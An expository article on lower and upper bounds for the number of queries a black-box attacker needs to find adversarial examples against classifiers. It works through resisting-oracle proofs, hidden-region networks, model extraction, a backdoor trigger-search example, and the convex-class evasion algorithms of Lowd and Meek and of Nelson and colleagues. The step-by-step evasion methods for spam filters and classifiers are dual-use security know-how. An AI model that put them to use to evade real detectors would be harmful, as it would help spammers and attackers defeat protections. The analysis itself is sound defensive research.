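# How many queries an attacker must make to find adversarial examples: lower bounds and what they imply

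## What does a query lower bound say, and about whom?

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image or an email, to one of a fixed list of classes. Many image classifiers are deep neural networks, whose internal numbers, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong and that lies within an allowed distance r, called the perturbation radius, of an input it gets right. For example, a network might label a photograph of a cat "dog" after a change too small for a person to notice. The input space has one dimension per input coordinate, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has dimension d = 3,072.

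A white-box attacker can read the whole classifier, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. Each submitted input, together with its answer, is a query. *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, gives the example of a spammer who opens a dummy webmail account and probes the spam filter with variants of a message. More probes take more resources and arouse more suspicion. The spammer can choose each variant based on all the earlier answers, which makes the queries adaptive.

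A query lower bound is a number of queries below which no attacker can reach a stated success rate, even with a method that nobody has invented yet. An experiment in which the best known attack takes 5,000 queries does not establish a lower bound, because a better attack might take 50.

The number of queries an attacker needs can depend heavily on what each query returns. A label answer is only the predicted class, while a score answer is a real number, such as the probability that the network assigns to a class. (Attack papers also call attacks that use labels hard-label or decision-based, and attacks that use scores soft-label or score-based.) Nelson and colleagues point out that if the score is a linear function of the input, d + 1 score answers are enough to solve for the whole function, which means 3,073 queries for the small colour image. Label answers from the same classifier can only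 locate its boundary approximately.

A score can also show how safe an input is. The margin γ is the difference between the score at the starting input and the score at which the predicted class changes. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) defines the score as one class's probability minus the largest probability of any other class, so the prediction changes at zero. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and the next most likely class 0.2, the margin is 0.5. If the score can change by at most L per unit of distance (L is the Lipschitz constant), no adversarial example is closer than γ/L to the starting input.

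### Hard to find, or not there at all

An attacker who already knows the classifier needs no queries, because they can compute an adversarial example themselves. Nelson and colleagues observe this for a family containing a single classifier. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, extend the point to training: an attacker who knows the training sample and the (deterministic) learning algorithm can rerun the training, so they need no queries either. Every query lower bound therefore depends on what the attacker doesn't know. It applies to a collection of classifiers that the attacker cannot yet tell apart, and it is the minimum number of answers needed to tell them apart well enough to find an adversarial example.

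Anything else the attacker knows shrinks the collection without using any queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) distinguishes query-based attacks from transfer-based ones, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and hopes that they also fool the target. A lower bound proved for an attacker who starts without a substitute need not hold for one who has it.

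A query lower bound also doesn't eliminate adversarial examples. Głuch and Urbanke distinguish a classifier's risk, which is the share of inputs it misclassifies unmodified, from its adversarial risk, which is the share that someone could get misclassified by moving each input a distance of at most r. Adversarial risk is a property of the classifier and doesn't depend on how many queries an attacker can make. A classifier with a risk of 1% and an adversarial risk of 40% is fragile even if its query lower bound is large. The bound would mean only that attackers without access to the weights have trouble exploiting that fragility, and a leak of the weights would remove this obstacle.

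(One detail of definition matters in some proofs. *Classifier gets it wrong* can mean that the label differs from the true class of the perturbed input, as Głuch and Urbanke have it, or that it differs from the label of the original, as in *Spanning Attack* (2020). The two agree as long as no perturbation within r changes what the input truly is.)

### Four choices that change the meaning of a bound

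Two theorems can both contain the phrase "at least q queries" and still be almost unrelated, because they differ in four other respects.

Query lower bounds differ in which classifiers they cover. Nelson and colleagues consider the worst case over a family of classifiers. The attacker knows the family, and the bound is the number of queries needed for its hardest member. A large bound means that every attacker with fewer queries fails on at least one classifier in the family. That classifier need not be the one a company has deployed, or one that training would ever produce. Głuch and Urbanke instead take the classifier from a training run whose sample the attacker has not seen, and let the attacker fail on a small share of runs. This is closer to attacking a real service, but the proof requires a mathematical characterization of what the training procedure produces.

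The attacker may also want to fool the classifier on one particular input or on a large share of all inputs. In Głuch and Urbanke's main definition, the attacker queries for a while, loses access, and must then commit to a rule that perturbs every input. The rule must cause errors on at least half the share of inputs that a white-box attacker could reach, so with an adversarial risk of 40% it must succeed on at least 20% of inputs. Getting a single photograph past a filter is a different and possibly much easier task, and a lower bound for the global task does not imply one for it. Głuch and Urbanke say that attacking a given point is a separate question.

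Lower bounds also differ in how small the perturbation must be. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker already holds one input of each class, for instance the spam message and some harmless email. The attacker can evade the filter by sending the harmless email, so the only difficulty is staying close to the original. Their attacker must find an input whose distance from the original is at most 1 + a times the smallest distance that works, where a is the tolerance. In other theorems, the attacker can use any misclassified input within distance r. If the nearest misclassified input is at distance 2, an attacker with a = 0.1 must find one within 2.2, while an attacker with r = 8 can use any within 8. A proof that the first task takes many queries doesn't show that the second does, but a method that solves the first in few queries also solves the second, because 2.2 is less than 8.

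Finally, bounds differ in how much computing time they allow the attacker. An information-theoretic bound holds even for an attacker with unlimited computing time, who could check every classifier consistent with the answers so far before making the next query. It therefore covers all real attackers. A computational bound covers only attackers with limited computing time, because the answers may contain enough information to find an adversarial example even though no feasible computation can extract it.

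By contrast, a theorem that few queries suffice may rely on calculations that nobody could run. Scarlett and Cevher (2019) describe a clear example, group testing, in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*. The task is to find k defective items among p by testing pools of items, where each test reveals whether the pool contains a defective one. Finding 8 among 1,024 takes at least 56 noiseless tests. When defective items are rare enough, a decoder with unlimited computing time needs close to the theoretical minimum number of tests as the number of items grows. It was an open problem, when they wrote, whether a fast decoder could do the same.

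### Halving and testing

Known lower bounds range from a few queries to a number exponential in the dimension. Most of this variation comes from how many possibilities one answer can rule out, as a guessing game illustrates.

Somebody hides a prize in one of N = 1,024 boxes. In the halving game, the player may ask any yes-or-no question, such as "is it in boxes 1 to 512?". Each answer removes half of the remaining boxes, so only one is left after log₂ 1,024 = 10 answers. In the testing game, the player may only ask "is it in this box?". A "no" removes one box, so in the worst case the player needs 1,023 questions to be certain, because the last box needs no test.

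Allowing the player to fail sometimes reduces the number of questions much more in the testing game than in the halving game. To win half the time, a player needs 9 questions in the halving game, one fewer than before, and 511 in the testing game, about half as many as before. Winning with probability 0.9 (failure probability κ = 0.1) takes 10 questions in the halving game and 921 in the testing game.

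Both games occur in real attacks. The attacker can use halving when they have an input on each side of the boundary, such as one that the classifier labels "spam" and another that it labels "normal". The label changes somewhere on the straight line between them. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries locate a change of label to within 1/1,024 of the line's length. The attacker has to use testing when the classifier is right everywhere near the starting input except in one small region in an unknown place. From a query outside that region, the attacker learns only that the region does not include that point. The number of places to hide a small region can grow exponentially with the dimension, and so can the number of queries.

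### Three ways to prove a bound

In the most direct method, the prover imagines an oracle with no fixed classifier. It gives each query the least helpful answer that still leaves some classifier in the family consistent with all the answers so far. In the testing game it keeps replying "no". After 1,022 questions two boxes remain, and whichever the player names, the prize could have been in the other. The answers are valid because a player with a fixed strategy would have received exactly the same ones if the prize had been in that other box from the start. In the halving game the oracle keeps the larger group of boxes each time, and the player still needs 10 questions. The argument yields worst-case bounds, and in this simple form it assumes the player does not randomize. For a player who does, the prover puts the prize in a random box and computes the chance of winning. No strategy does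 better on its worst box than on average, so a bound on the average also holds for the worst case.

Counting leaves goes about it differently. Draw the attacker's whole strategy as a tree: the root holds the opening query, each possible answer leads along a branch to the next query, and each end point, or leaf, holds the attacker's final output. With two possible answers and q queries there are at most 2^q leaves, hence at most 2^q different outputs. If any single output works against at most a fraction p of the possible classifiers, the attacker succeeds against at most a fraction 2^q · p of them, and so

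q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/p).

With p = 1/1,024 and κ = 0.1, this gives 9.85, so the attacker needs at least 10 queries. Głuch and Urbanke use such a tree to prove their general lower bound. The method gives a stronger bound when something is known about the tree's shape. In the testing game, a "yes" ends the search, so q questions produce only q + 1 useful leaves, compared with 2^q for halving. The same count then gives the exact figure of 921 questions. If each answer is one of ten labels, the tree branches ten ways. Three answers distinguish at most 1,000 cases, which is too few for 1,024 boxes, but four are enough if the labels split the boxes evenly enough. If the answers are exact real-valued scores, the number of branches has no limit, so counting alone gives no useful lower bound.

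The last method measures information. Uncertainty comes in bits, and a prize that is equally likely to be in any of M boxes carries log₂ M of them. The mutual information I(V; Y) between a secret V and the answers Y is the uncertainty about V before anyone sees Y, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Fano's inequality turns this into a probability of error. For a secret that is equally likely to be any of M things,

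P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(V; Y) + 1)/log₂ M.

To name the secret reliably, an attacker must collect nearly all of its log₂ M bits. If one answer carries at most b bits, then q answers carry at most qb, so the attacker needs at least ((1 − κ) log₂ M − 1)/b queries. Scarlett and Cevher show that the qb limit still holds when the attacker chooses queries adaptively, which makes the inequality usable here.

For 1,024 boxes and κ = 0.1, the player must collect 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 bits. A halving question gives one bit, so the bound is 8 questions, compared with a true value of 10. In the testing game, the first question gives only about 0.011 of a bit because the answer is almost certainly "no". Adding up the information over the whole search gives a bound of 768 questions, compared with a true value of 921. Fano's inequality gives bounds a little below the true values in both games, but it also works with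 noisy answers and requires only an estimate of how much the answers reveal.

That estimate has to cover the whole sequence of answers, though, and multiplying up from a single answer can give a badly wrong result. Hwang and Seok (2026) give an example in *What Response Marginals Miss*. Their problem concerns backdoors, patterns planted in a network that make it return a chosen label, but the counting is the same. The searcher knows a list of H possible networks, each with its own working trigger, and must find the trigger for the one at hand from label answers. Hwang and Seok constructed two such lists so that, for any single query, the labels returned by a randomly chosen network have the same distribution in both. A first query therefore gives the same number of bits in either case. Yet with H = 48, one list takes 5 queries and the other 15, and as H grows, the first number grows like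 log H and the second like H.

For two thirds of the networks in the faster list, each useful query reveals a different binary digit of the network's number. The slower list takes more queries because its first query reveals roughly which half of those networks contains the right one, and later queries mostly repeat that information, ruling out one network at a time. If the searcher learns only whether the trigger worked, both lists become the testing game and take exactly H − 1 queries, which is 47 here.

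Hwang and Seok also trained image classifiers to implement the lists for H = 12, 24 and 48, and the predicted query counts held exactly. Trained networks can therefore form a family that takes many queries to search. But Hwang and Seok designed the table of answers these networks followed for this purpose, so the result is not evidence that ordinary training produces such families.

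## Why can the number of queries grow exponentially with dimension?

An attacker who receives scores starts at an input with score γ and searches within distance r for a point where the score is below zero. Mathematicians in optimization studied this kind of search decades before anyone attacked a neural network, and proved that it can take a number of queries exponential in the dimension.

### Searching for the lowest point of an unknown function

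*Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, a lecture by Nesterov (2012), proves an exponential lower bound in a few lines. An unknown function assigns a value to every point of the unit cube in n dimensions (all coordinates between 0 and 1). A searcher can query the value at any point and wants to find a point whose value is within ε of the minimum. The searcher knows only that the function has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that its value changes by at most L times the largest change in any coordinate. In the worst case, the searcher needs at least (L/2ε)^n queries, which is ten billion when L = 1, ε = 0.05 and n = 10.

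To prove the bound, we divide the cube into p^n equal small cubes and let an oracle answer 0 to every query. If the searcher makes fewer than p^n queries, counting the final choice of point as one, at least one small cube contains no queried point. After the search ends, we choose a function that is 0 everywhere except in one such cube, where it dips to −L/(2p) at the centre. This function is consistent with every answer, but the searcher has found no point where it is below 0. The dip is deeper than ε as long as p is below L/(2ε), which gives the bound up to rounding.

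Nesterov calls this a resisting oracle. It is the same oracle that kept answering "no" in the testing game, with small cubes as the boxes. Nesterov adds that no method does better in the worst case than checking the points of a uniform grid.

In *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017) credit a stronger version to Nemirovski and Yudin (1983). In that version, each query returns the function's value and all its derivatives at a point, and the derivatives up to order p are Lipschitz. The number of queries still grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(d/p). Smoothness divides the exponent by p, but the growth in d remains exponential.

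These bounds are information-theoretic. In *Information-Based Complexity of Convex Programming*, Nemirovski (1994) lets the searcher choose the next point using any function of the answers so far, even one that no computer could evaluate.

### A cone around a secret point

The same argument carries over to adversarial examples. The versions below are an application of the optimization result, not theorems from the literature on attacks. (The published lower bound of Głuch and Urbanke uses the entropy of the decision boundaries, a measure of how unpredictable they are, where this one uses dimension and margin.)

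Take a correctly classified input x with score γ, and let the attacker move it by a Euclidean distance of at most r. The prover draws a secret centre c uniformly from the ball of radius r around x and chooses a radius ρ slightly larger than γ/L. The classifier's score at an input z is

f(z) = γ − L · max(0, ρ − ‖z − c‖).

The score equals γ everywhere outside the ball of radius ρ around c. Inside the ball, it falls linearly toward c with slope L, reaching γ − Lρ at c. This value is just below zero because ρ is just above γ/L, so c and the points very close to it are adversarial examples.

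Suppose the attacker doesn't randomize. Their first query cannot depend on c, since they know nothing about c yet. If it misses the cone, the answer is γ, which they could have predicted, so they could have chosen the second query in advance. The same is true of every later query until one hits the cone. Until then, the attacker follows a fixed list of queries z₁, …, z_q, followed by a final output, so choosing queries adaptively gains nothing.

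The cone covers a given point on this list only if c lies within ρ of it. The probability of that is at most the volume of a ball of radius ρ divided by the volume of a ball of radius r, which is (ρ/r)^d. Adding up over the q queries and the final output, and letting ρ approach γ/L, gives

P(success) ≤ (q + 1) · (γ/(Lr))^d.

An attacker with failure probability κ therefore needs about (1 − κ)(Lr/γ)^d queries. (A centre within ρ of x would change the starting score itself. Excluding such centres multiplies the bound on success by 1/(1 − (ρ/r)^d), which is negligible unless the bound was weak anyway.)

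This calculation counts any query that lands on the cone as a success, although the attacker may have reached only its slope and not a misclassified point. The simplification barely changes the total, because one score on the slope gives the distance to c, and d more scores from nearby points give enough distances to solve for c. In 3,072 dimensions, this adds about 3,072 queries.

The same bound holds for an attacker who randomizes, because that attacker is choosing at random among fixed strategies. As with the randomly placed prize, a bound on the average over all positions of c also holds for the worst position. The worst position depends on the attacker. The theorem doesn't give a single classifier that resists every attacker, because an attacker who happens to try the right c first succeeds immediately.

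### From 20 queries to 10^925

The ratio Lr/γ is the distance r that the attacker may move divided by γ/L, the distance within which the Lipschitz constant rules out adversarial examples. If the ratio is 1 or less, no adversarial example exists. If it is above 1, the attacker needs about (Lr/γ)^d queries to be certain of success. The columns below correspond to a 28 by 28 grey image, a 32 by 32 colour image and a 224 by 224 colour image.

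| Lr/γ | d = 784 | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^236 | 10^925 | 10^45,313 |
| 1.01 | 2,400 | 2 × 10^13 | 10^650 |
| 1.001 | 2 | 20 | 2 × 10^65 |

To give a sense of scale, *Global optimization*, a set of TU Delft lecture slides, describes an imaginary computer with one proton-sized processor for every proton in the universe. It would make about 10^168 evaluations if it ran for ten times the universe's present age.

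Accepting a high failure rate doesn't help the attacker much either. With a million queries and a ratio of 1.01, the attacker has at most about a 1 in 19 million chance of success on the small colour image. At a ratio of 1.001, however, the theorem is so weak that it leaves open whether 20 queries would be enough.

A ratio of 1.01 already makes the search hopeless, even though the cone is then about 99% as wide as the ball that contains its centre. The chance of hitting the cone depends on its volume, and most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball with 99% of the radius of another has only 4 × 10^−14 of its volume.

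The bound also grows with L, because a larger L lets the prover use narrower cones, which make the hardest classifier in the family harder to search. This concerns only the hardest classifier, so a company does not make its own classifier harder to attack just by making it steeper.

An upper bound shows that the exponential growth doesn't come from loose estimates. The volume argument in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) implies that a uniformly random query hits a given ball with probability at least (ball radius/domain diameter)^d, so roughly (2Lr/γ)^d random queries find the cone. The number of queries needed therefore lies between (Lr/γ)^d and (2Lr/γ)^d, up to modest factors.

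All of this assumes that queries return scores. An attacker who gets only labels cannot see the slope of the cone, so they must hit the misclassified region at its centre. The prover can make that region's radius, ρ − γ/L, as small as they like, so the number of queries needed has no limit, even in one dimension. Scores limit the number because a Lipschitz classifier's score cannot drop abruptly from γ to zero, so every adversarial example is surrounded by a region of lowered scores at least γ/L wide.

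Someone who wants to verify that a classifier is safe faces the same difficulty as the attacker. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) shows this for a certifier whose queries return only labels and who uses them to estimate how often small perturbations fool the classifier. For some simple families of classifiers, no finite number of queries is always enough. Relaxing the certifier's task makes more families certifiable, but some simple ones still cannot be certified.

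A related lower bound applies to the queries a learner makes during training, rather than to an attacker's queries. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers conjunctions, which are rules such as "spam if all of these words are present", on inputs made of bits. The learner may ask for labels of inputs near the training examples, and the adversary may flip up to k bits. When the inputs are uniformly distributed, learning a robust rule takes at least 2^(k−1) such queries, or 524,288 for k = 20. This bound grows exponentially with k, not with the dimension.

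### A small network with a hidden region

A small neural network can compute a version of the cone exactly. It needs only ReLU units, the standard building block of deep networks, which output max(0, a) for an input a. Two of these units can compute an absolute value, because |a| = max(0, a) + max(0, −a).

Let the attacker now change every coordinate by at most r, as many attack papers do. The allowed inputs form a cube around x with 2^d corners, and the prover places c at a random corner, so that each coordinate of c is either r above or r below that of x. The score is

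f(z) = γ − s · max(0, r − ‖z − c‖₁),

where ‖z − c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences and s is a slope with s · r > γ. Computing the absolute values takes 2d units in the first layer, and the outer maximum takes one unit in the second. For the small colour image that is 6,145 units altogether, far fewer than in an ordinary image classifier. At c the sum is zero, so the score is γ − s · r, which is negative.

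Any two corners differ by 2r in at least one coordinate, so cones of radius r around them don't overlap. Each query can therefore hit the cone of at most one corner and rule out at most one position for c. This is the testing game with 2^d boxes, and

P(success) ≤ (q + 1)/2^d.

For d = 3,072, 2^d is again about 10^925. The corner version also works on image files, where every pixel has one of 256 brightness levels. If r is a whole number of levels and no pixel of x is within r of the darkest or brightest level, every corner is a valid image, so the hardness doesn't depend on hiding c between the pixel values an attacker can submit.

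A white-box attacker needs no queries, because they can read the coordinates of c from the first layer, where they appear as the units' constant terms. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that lowers the score fastest, still fails when it starts from x. The sum of coordinate differences between x and c is d · r, far more than the cone's radius, so the score around x is flat and the gradient is exactly zero. A failed gradient attack therefore doesn't show that a network has no adversarial examples, even when the attacker has the weights.

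This network is extremely steep, but the hardness doesn't depend on that. Measured by the largest change to any coordinate, its Lipschitz constant is s · d, which makes Lr/γ about 3,072. A gentler network also works if it uses only corners that differ from one another in at least a quarter of their coordinates and gives the cones a radius of rd/4. The cones still don't overlap, and s now needs to be only slightly above 4γ/(rd), which brings Lr/γ down to about 4. To count the usable corners, we can repeatedly pick one and discard all those that differ from it in fewer than a quarter of the coordinates. Each pick removes at most 2^(0.812d) corners, so at least 2^(0.188d) picks are possible. For d = 3,072, this leaves more than 10^173 corners where an adversarial example could be hidden.

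The closest published result concerns model extraction, in which an attacker builds a copy of a network by querying it. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) prove in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that some networks of depth 2 and width 3k take on the order of p^k queries to copy exactly, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. These networks return a non-zero value on at most a p^−k share of inputs, and a copy that misses this region is not exact. With 8-bit pixels (p = 256) and k = 10, such a network has a width of only 30 but takes about 10^24 queries to copy. The theorem isn't about adversarial examples, but a similar region with a large enough effect on the score would contain some.

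Jagielski and colleagues also note that the difficulty depends on the attacker seeing only inputs and outputs. They cite work that used another kind of access, recovering a network from the power consumption of the chip running it. Having the weights is not always enough, though. They prove that, even with both sets of weights, deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard, and so probably infeasible for large networks in the worst case. The corner network is easy to read because nobody tried to disguise it. Whether cryptography can hide a region from someone who reads the weights is a separate question.

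### What the proof needs

The proof relies on two conditions. First, the misclassified region, together with any surrounding inputs whose answers help reveal where it is, must fill an exponentially small share of the inputs within reach. Second, the answers everywhere else must not depend on where the region is.

Without the first condition, an attacker can find adversarial examples by random guessing. If one in 1,000 of the inputs within the attacker's reach is misclassified, random queries find one after 1,000 attempts on average, regardless of the dimension.

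The second condition can fail through a change to the classifier that is almost invisible. Add to the Euclidean cone a slight slope towards c, so that the score outside the cone is

γ − η · (2r − ‖z − c‖)

for some tiny η, say one billionth. The misclassified region has hardly changed. But an attacker who knows the family can now work out the distance to c from any single score. Distances from d + 1 suitably placed points determine c, because subtracting one squared distance from each of the others leaves d linear equations in the d unknown coordinates. The attacker needs 3,073 queries where they previously needed 10^925.

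This works only if the service returns very precise scores. If it rounds them to four decimal places, a slope of one billionth will usually disappear, and the search will again take exponentially many queries. The same classifier can therefore satisfy the condition with rounded scores and violate it with exact ones, because the condition depends on what an attacker can learn from the answers.

The proof doesn't need the score to be flat outside the cone. It also works, with somewhat different constants, for a background score that varies, as long as it stays above zero within distance r and is the same wherever the prover puts c. An attacker can follow the slopes of this background indefinitely without learning anything about c. Beyond distance r, the classifier can have ordinary regions for other classes. Trained networks rarely have zero gradients, but that alone doesn't make the theorem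 irrelevant to them.

Carmon and colleagues discuss the easier problem of finding a stationary point, where the gradient is nearly zero. Gradient descent finds one in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the dimension, provided the function's gradient is Lipschitz. This doesn't help against the flat version of the cone classifier, because the attacker already starts at a stationary point.

A region that fills only a tiny fraction of the ball around x can still be easy to detect with queries outside the ball. Suppose the network has a single ReLU unit, which lowers the score on one side of a hyperplane, a flat boundary that extends through the whole input space. If d = 3,072, Lr/γ = 2 and the boundary passes about halfway between x and the edge of the ball, the affected part of the ball is less than 10^−191 of its volume. An attacker who queries only within the ball will never find it.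 But if the service accepts inputs far from x, the attacker can query two distant points in opposite directions, chosen at random, and one of them will almost certainly be on the affected side. With d more queries on that side, the attacker can work out the slope, which gives the direction in which to move x, for a total of 3,074 queries.

This helps explain why the corner network has a second layer, which lets it confine the cone on all sides. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) gives an algorithm that efficiently learns any network with one layer of ReLU units from queries. But the error is averaged over Gaussian (normally distributed) inputs, so the learned copy could still be wrong in a small region around a particular x.

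The same paper suggests that a service could use query lower bounds to help decide how many queries to allow each user. The hidden-region bound would justify a generous limit only if the provider had reason to believe that its network satisfies both conditions. There is some evidence that trained networks have parts that random queries don't reach. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) reports that networks trained on small images of digits and clothing contain neurons that are always active, and that switching them off with random Gaussian inputs would take a number of queries exponential in the network's depth. But an always-active neuron is not a misclassified region, and an attacker doesn't have to query at random, so this falls well short of showing that trained networks meet the conditions.

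Some assumptions about a function's shape make a hidden dip impossible. A convex function, which curves upwards like a bowl, is flat only at its minimum, and its slope at any other point shows which side the minimum is on. For convex functions on a line segment with values between 0 and V, Nemirovski shows that about log₂(V/ε) queries are enough if each one returns a slope as well as a value. As in the halving game, about 10 queries are enough when V/ε = 1,024.

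## Does it help the attacker if one class is convex?

A convex class can help an attacker who receives only labels. A class is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so once the attacker finds two inputs with that class's label, they know the label of every input on the segment between them without another query. They still can't follow slopes to a minimum, which is how a convex function can be minimized in few queries. How much a convex class helps depends on which class is convex and on how the attacker measures the size of a perturbation.

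Research on this problem began with linear classifiers, which flag an input (as spam, say) if a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) give a method for an attacker who has one flagged and one unflagged input. The attacker changes the flagged input's features one at a time to match the unflagged input until the label changes. This takes at most d queries, and the last feature changed must have a non-zero weight. A binary search on this feature finds a point very close to the boundary, and a line search from there along each other feature gives its relative weight. Lowd and Meek measure the size of a perturbation by multiplying the absolute change to each feature by a penalty for that feature and adding up the results. The smallest perturbation that gets past a linear classifier then changes only one feature, the one with the most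 weight per unit of penalty. If the weighted sum has to fall by 12, changing a feature with weight 6 and penalty 1 gives a perturbation of size 2, while changing one with weight 8 and penalty 4 gives a perturbation of size 6.

This method reconstructs the classifier before evading it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) describes attacks that skip the reconstruction and don't assume a flat boundary. They require only that one of the two classes is convex, which covers linear classifiers, anomaly detectors with a spherical boundary, and any class formed by intersecting half-spaces. As before, the attacker has one input of each class and must get within a factor of 1 + a of the smallest cost. The attacker also knows some cost below which the classifier detects every change to x, the input they want to disguise.

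### Changing one coordinate at a time

Suppose the detected class is convex and the cost is the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. The inputs within cost C of x form a region with 2d corners. Each corner differs from x in only one coordinate, by +C or −C. In two dimensions the region is a diamond with four corners.

Every other point in the region is a weighted average of the corners. If the classifier detects all 2d corners, it also detects everything within cost C, so the cheapest evasion costs at least C. If it misses a corner, the attacker has an evasion that costs C. At most 2d queries therefore either raise the lower bound on the cheapest cost to C or reduce the upper bound to C.

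The attacker can now run a binary search on the cost. Because the tolerance is a ratio, each step tries the geometric mean of the two current bounds. If G is the ratio between the initial bounds, the number of steps is

L = ⌈log₂(log₂ G / log₂(1 + a))⌉.

If the initial bounds are a factor of 1,000 apart, the ratio falls to 31.6, 5.6, 2.4, 1.54, 1.24, 1.11 and 1.06, so a tolerance of a = 0.1 takes L = 7 steps (L here is the number of steps, not the Lipschitz constant). With 6,144 corners for the small colour image, the attack makes at most 7 × 6,144 = 43,008 queries.

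The attacker can often end a step before testing every corner, because one undetected corner is enough to lower the upper bound. They can also permanently drop every direction in which the classifier detected the corner at that cost. By convexity, the classifier also detects every smaller change in those directions, so none of them contains a lower-cost evasion than the one just found.

Nelson and colleagues improve on this by mixing two ways of searching. The attacker picks one direction and takes K binary-search steps along it alone, then tests the resulting lower cost in all the other directions. If the classifier detects every one of those inputs, the attacker has completed K steps with only one round of queries in the other directions. If it misses one, the attacker can drop at least the direction they started with. The first outcome can occur at most ⌈L/K⌉ times and the second at most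 2d − 1 times. With K = ⌈√L⌉, the total is at most

L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) · 2d.

In the example, the limit for the mixed search is 43,015 queries, seven more than for the simple search, so mixing gains nothing. Mixing helps when the attacker wants more precision. For a = 0.001, L is 13, and the limits are 55,309 queries for the mixed search and 79,872 for the simple search.

No method can do much better. Nelson and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least max(d, L) queries in the worst case, or 3,072 in the example. The L comes from the oracle of the halving game, which always leaves the larger part of the range open. The d comes from an oracle that detects everything that costs less than the initial upper bound. Any d queried points lie on a common hyperplane, and the attacker has queried nothing on the side of it facing x. On that side, the detected class might extend no further than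 the initial lower bound. The cheapest evasion could therefore cost as much as the upper bound or as little as the lower one. If these are more than a factor of 1 + a apart, no single output is good enough in both cases.

The attacker doesn't need an undetected input to start with, either. They can take a known lower bound on the ℓ1 change needed to evade detection and test all 2d directions at 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 times that bound, squaring the multiplier each round until an input goes undetected. If the smallest change that works is 1,000 times the bound, this takes four rounds, or at most 24,576 extra queries when d = 3,072.

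The method assumes the attacker can query any point in the feature space. For an image, the attacker would have to make the entire change in one colour value of one pixel, and the smallest sufficient change may fall outside the range of brightness the file format allows. A spammer has a similar problem, because they must write an actual message with the features they want to query.

### The same search with Euclidean distance

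The axis directions give much less information about Euclidean distance. If the classifier detects both points at distance C on every axis, convexity guarantees only that it detects everything within C/√d. For the small colour image, √d is about 55, so the two bounds can remain a factor of 55 apart no matter how precisely the attacker searches each axis.

More directions help only if there are exponentially many. With a convex detected class and Euclidean distance, Nelson and colleagues prove that an attacker with tolerance a needs at least

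[(1 + a)² / ((1 + a)² − 1)]^((d−2)/2)

queries in the worst case.

The proof uses an oracle that detects every query within distance R of x and none beyond it, where R is the initial upper bound. One classifier that fits these answers has a ball of radius R as its detected class. The nearest undetected inputs are then at distance R, so the attacker can output any of them.

Another possible detected class is the same ball with one slice cut off by a plane. If the plane's distance from x is slightly less than R/(1 + a), the nearest undetected input is at the center of the cut. An acceptable output must then be less than R from x, so the attacker has to find a point in the missing slice. Seen from x, every such point lies within about an angle φ of the direction of the cut, where cos φ = 1/(1 + a). To rule out every possible slice, the attacker must query in enough directions that every direction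 is within φ of one of them.

These queries must cover a sphere with caps of half-angle φ. Each cap covers at most a fraction (sin φ)^(d−2) of the surface, so at least (1/sin φ)^(d−2) caps are needed. Substituting sin²φ = 1 − 1/(1 + a)² gives the formula. Nearly the same bound holds for an attacker who randomizes. If the prover cuts the slice in a random direction, each query finds it with probability at most (sin φ)^(d−2), so an attacker who succeeds half the time needs at least about half as many queries as the deterministic bound requires.

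The table gives the bound for the small colour image and for a 224 by 224 colour image. The first column is 1 + a, the factor by which the attacker's perturbation may exceed the smallest one.

| Factor allowed | Half-angle of each cap | Queries, d = 3,072 | Queries, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 25° | 10^1,167 | 10^57,242 |
| 2 | 60° | 10^192 | 10^9,403 |
| 5 | 78° | 10^27 | 10^1,334 |
| 10 | 84° | 5 × 10^6 | 10^328 |
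| 20 | 87° | 47 | 7 × 10^81 |
| √d | almost 90° | under 2 | under 2 |

A cap with a half-angle of 84° is nearly a hemisphere, but in 3,072 dimensions it covers at most a five-millionth of the sphere. This is because most of the surface lies very close to the equator, whichever point we choose as the pole, and the cap stops 6° short of the equator.

The last two entries for the small image understate the difficulty, because the bound of d queries holds for every convex cost function. If the initial bounds are a factor of 1,000 apart, an attacker who accepts a factor of 20 still needs at least 3,072 queries. At a factor of 61 (1.1 times √d), the axis search succeeds with at most 43,015 queries.

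The theorem is therefore about finding a perturbation close to the smallest possible. In the worst case behind the proof, the attacker already has an undetected input at distance R and can find others in every direction. If a perturbation of size R is acceptable, the attacker needs no queries. Reducing it by 10%, or by half, takes exponentially many.

The bound still applies to an attacker with a fixed perturbation radius r. The prover can choose a ball whose radius is just above r and cut a slice that reaches slightly inside r. The same calculation then applies, with r divided by the distance to the nearest undetected input in place of 1 + a. If that distance is 1, the formula requires 10^1,167 queries for r = 1.1 but only 47 for r = 20. The number of queries therefore depends on how much slack the classifier leaves, and the theorem doesn't establish how much trained networks leave in practice.

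Like the cone around a secret point, the missing slice takes up a tiny share of the directions, and the attacker must find it. This time the classifier is very simple. Its detected class is convex, and a point belongs to it exactly when it lies within a fixed distance of x and on a given side of one plane.

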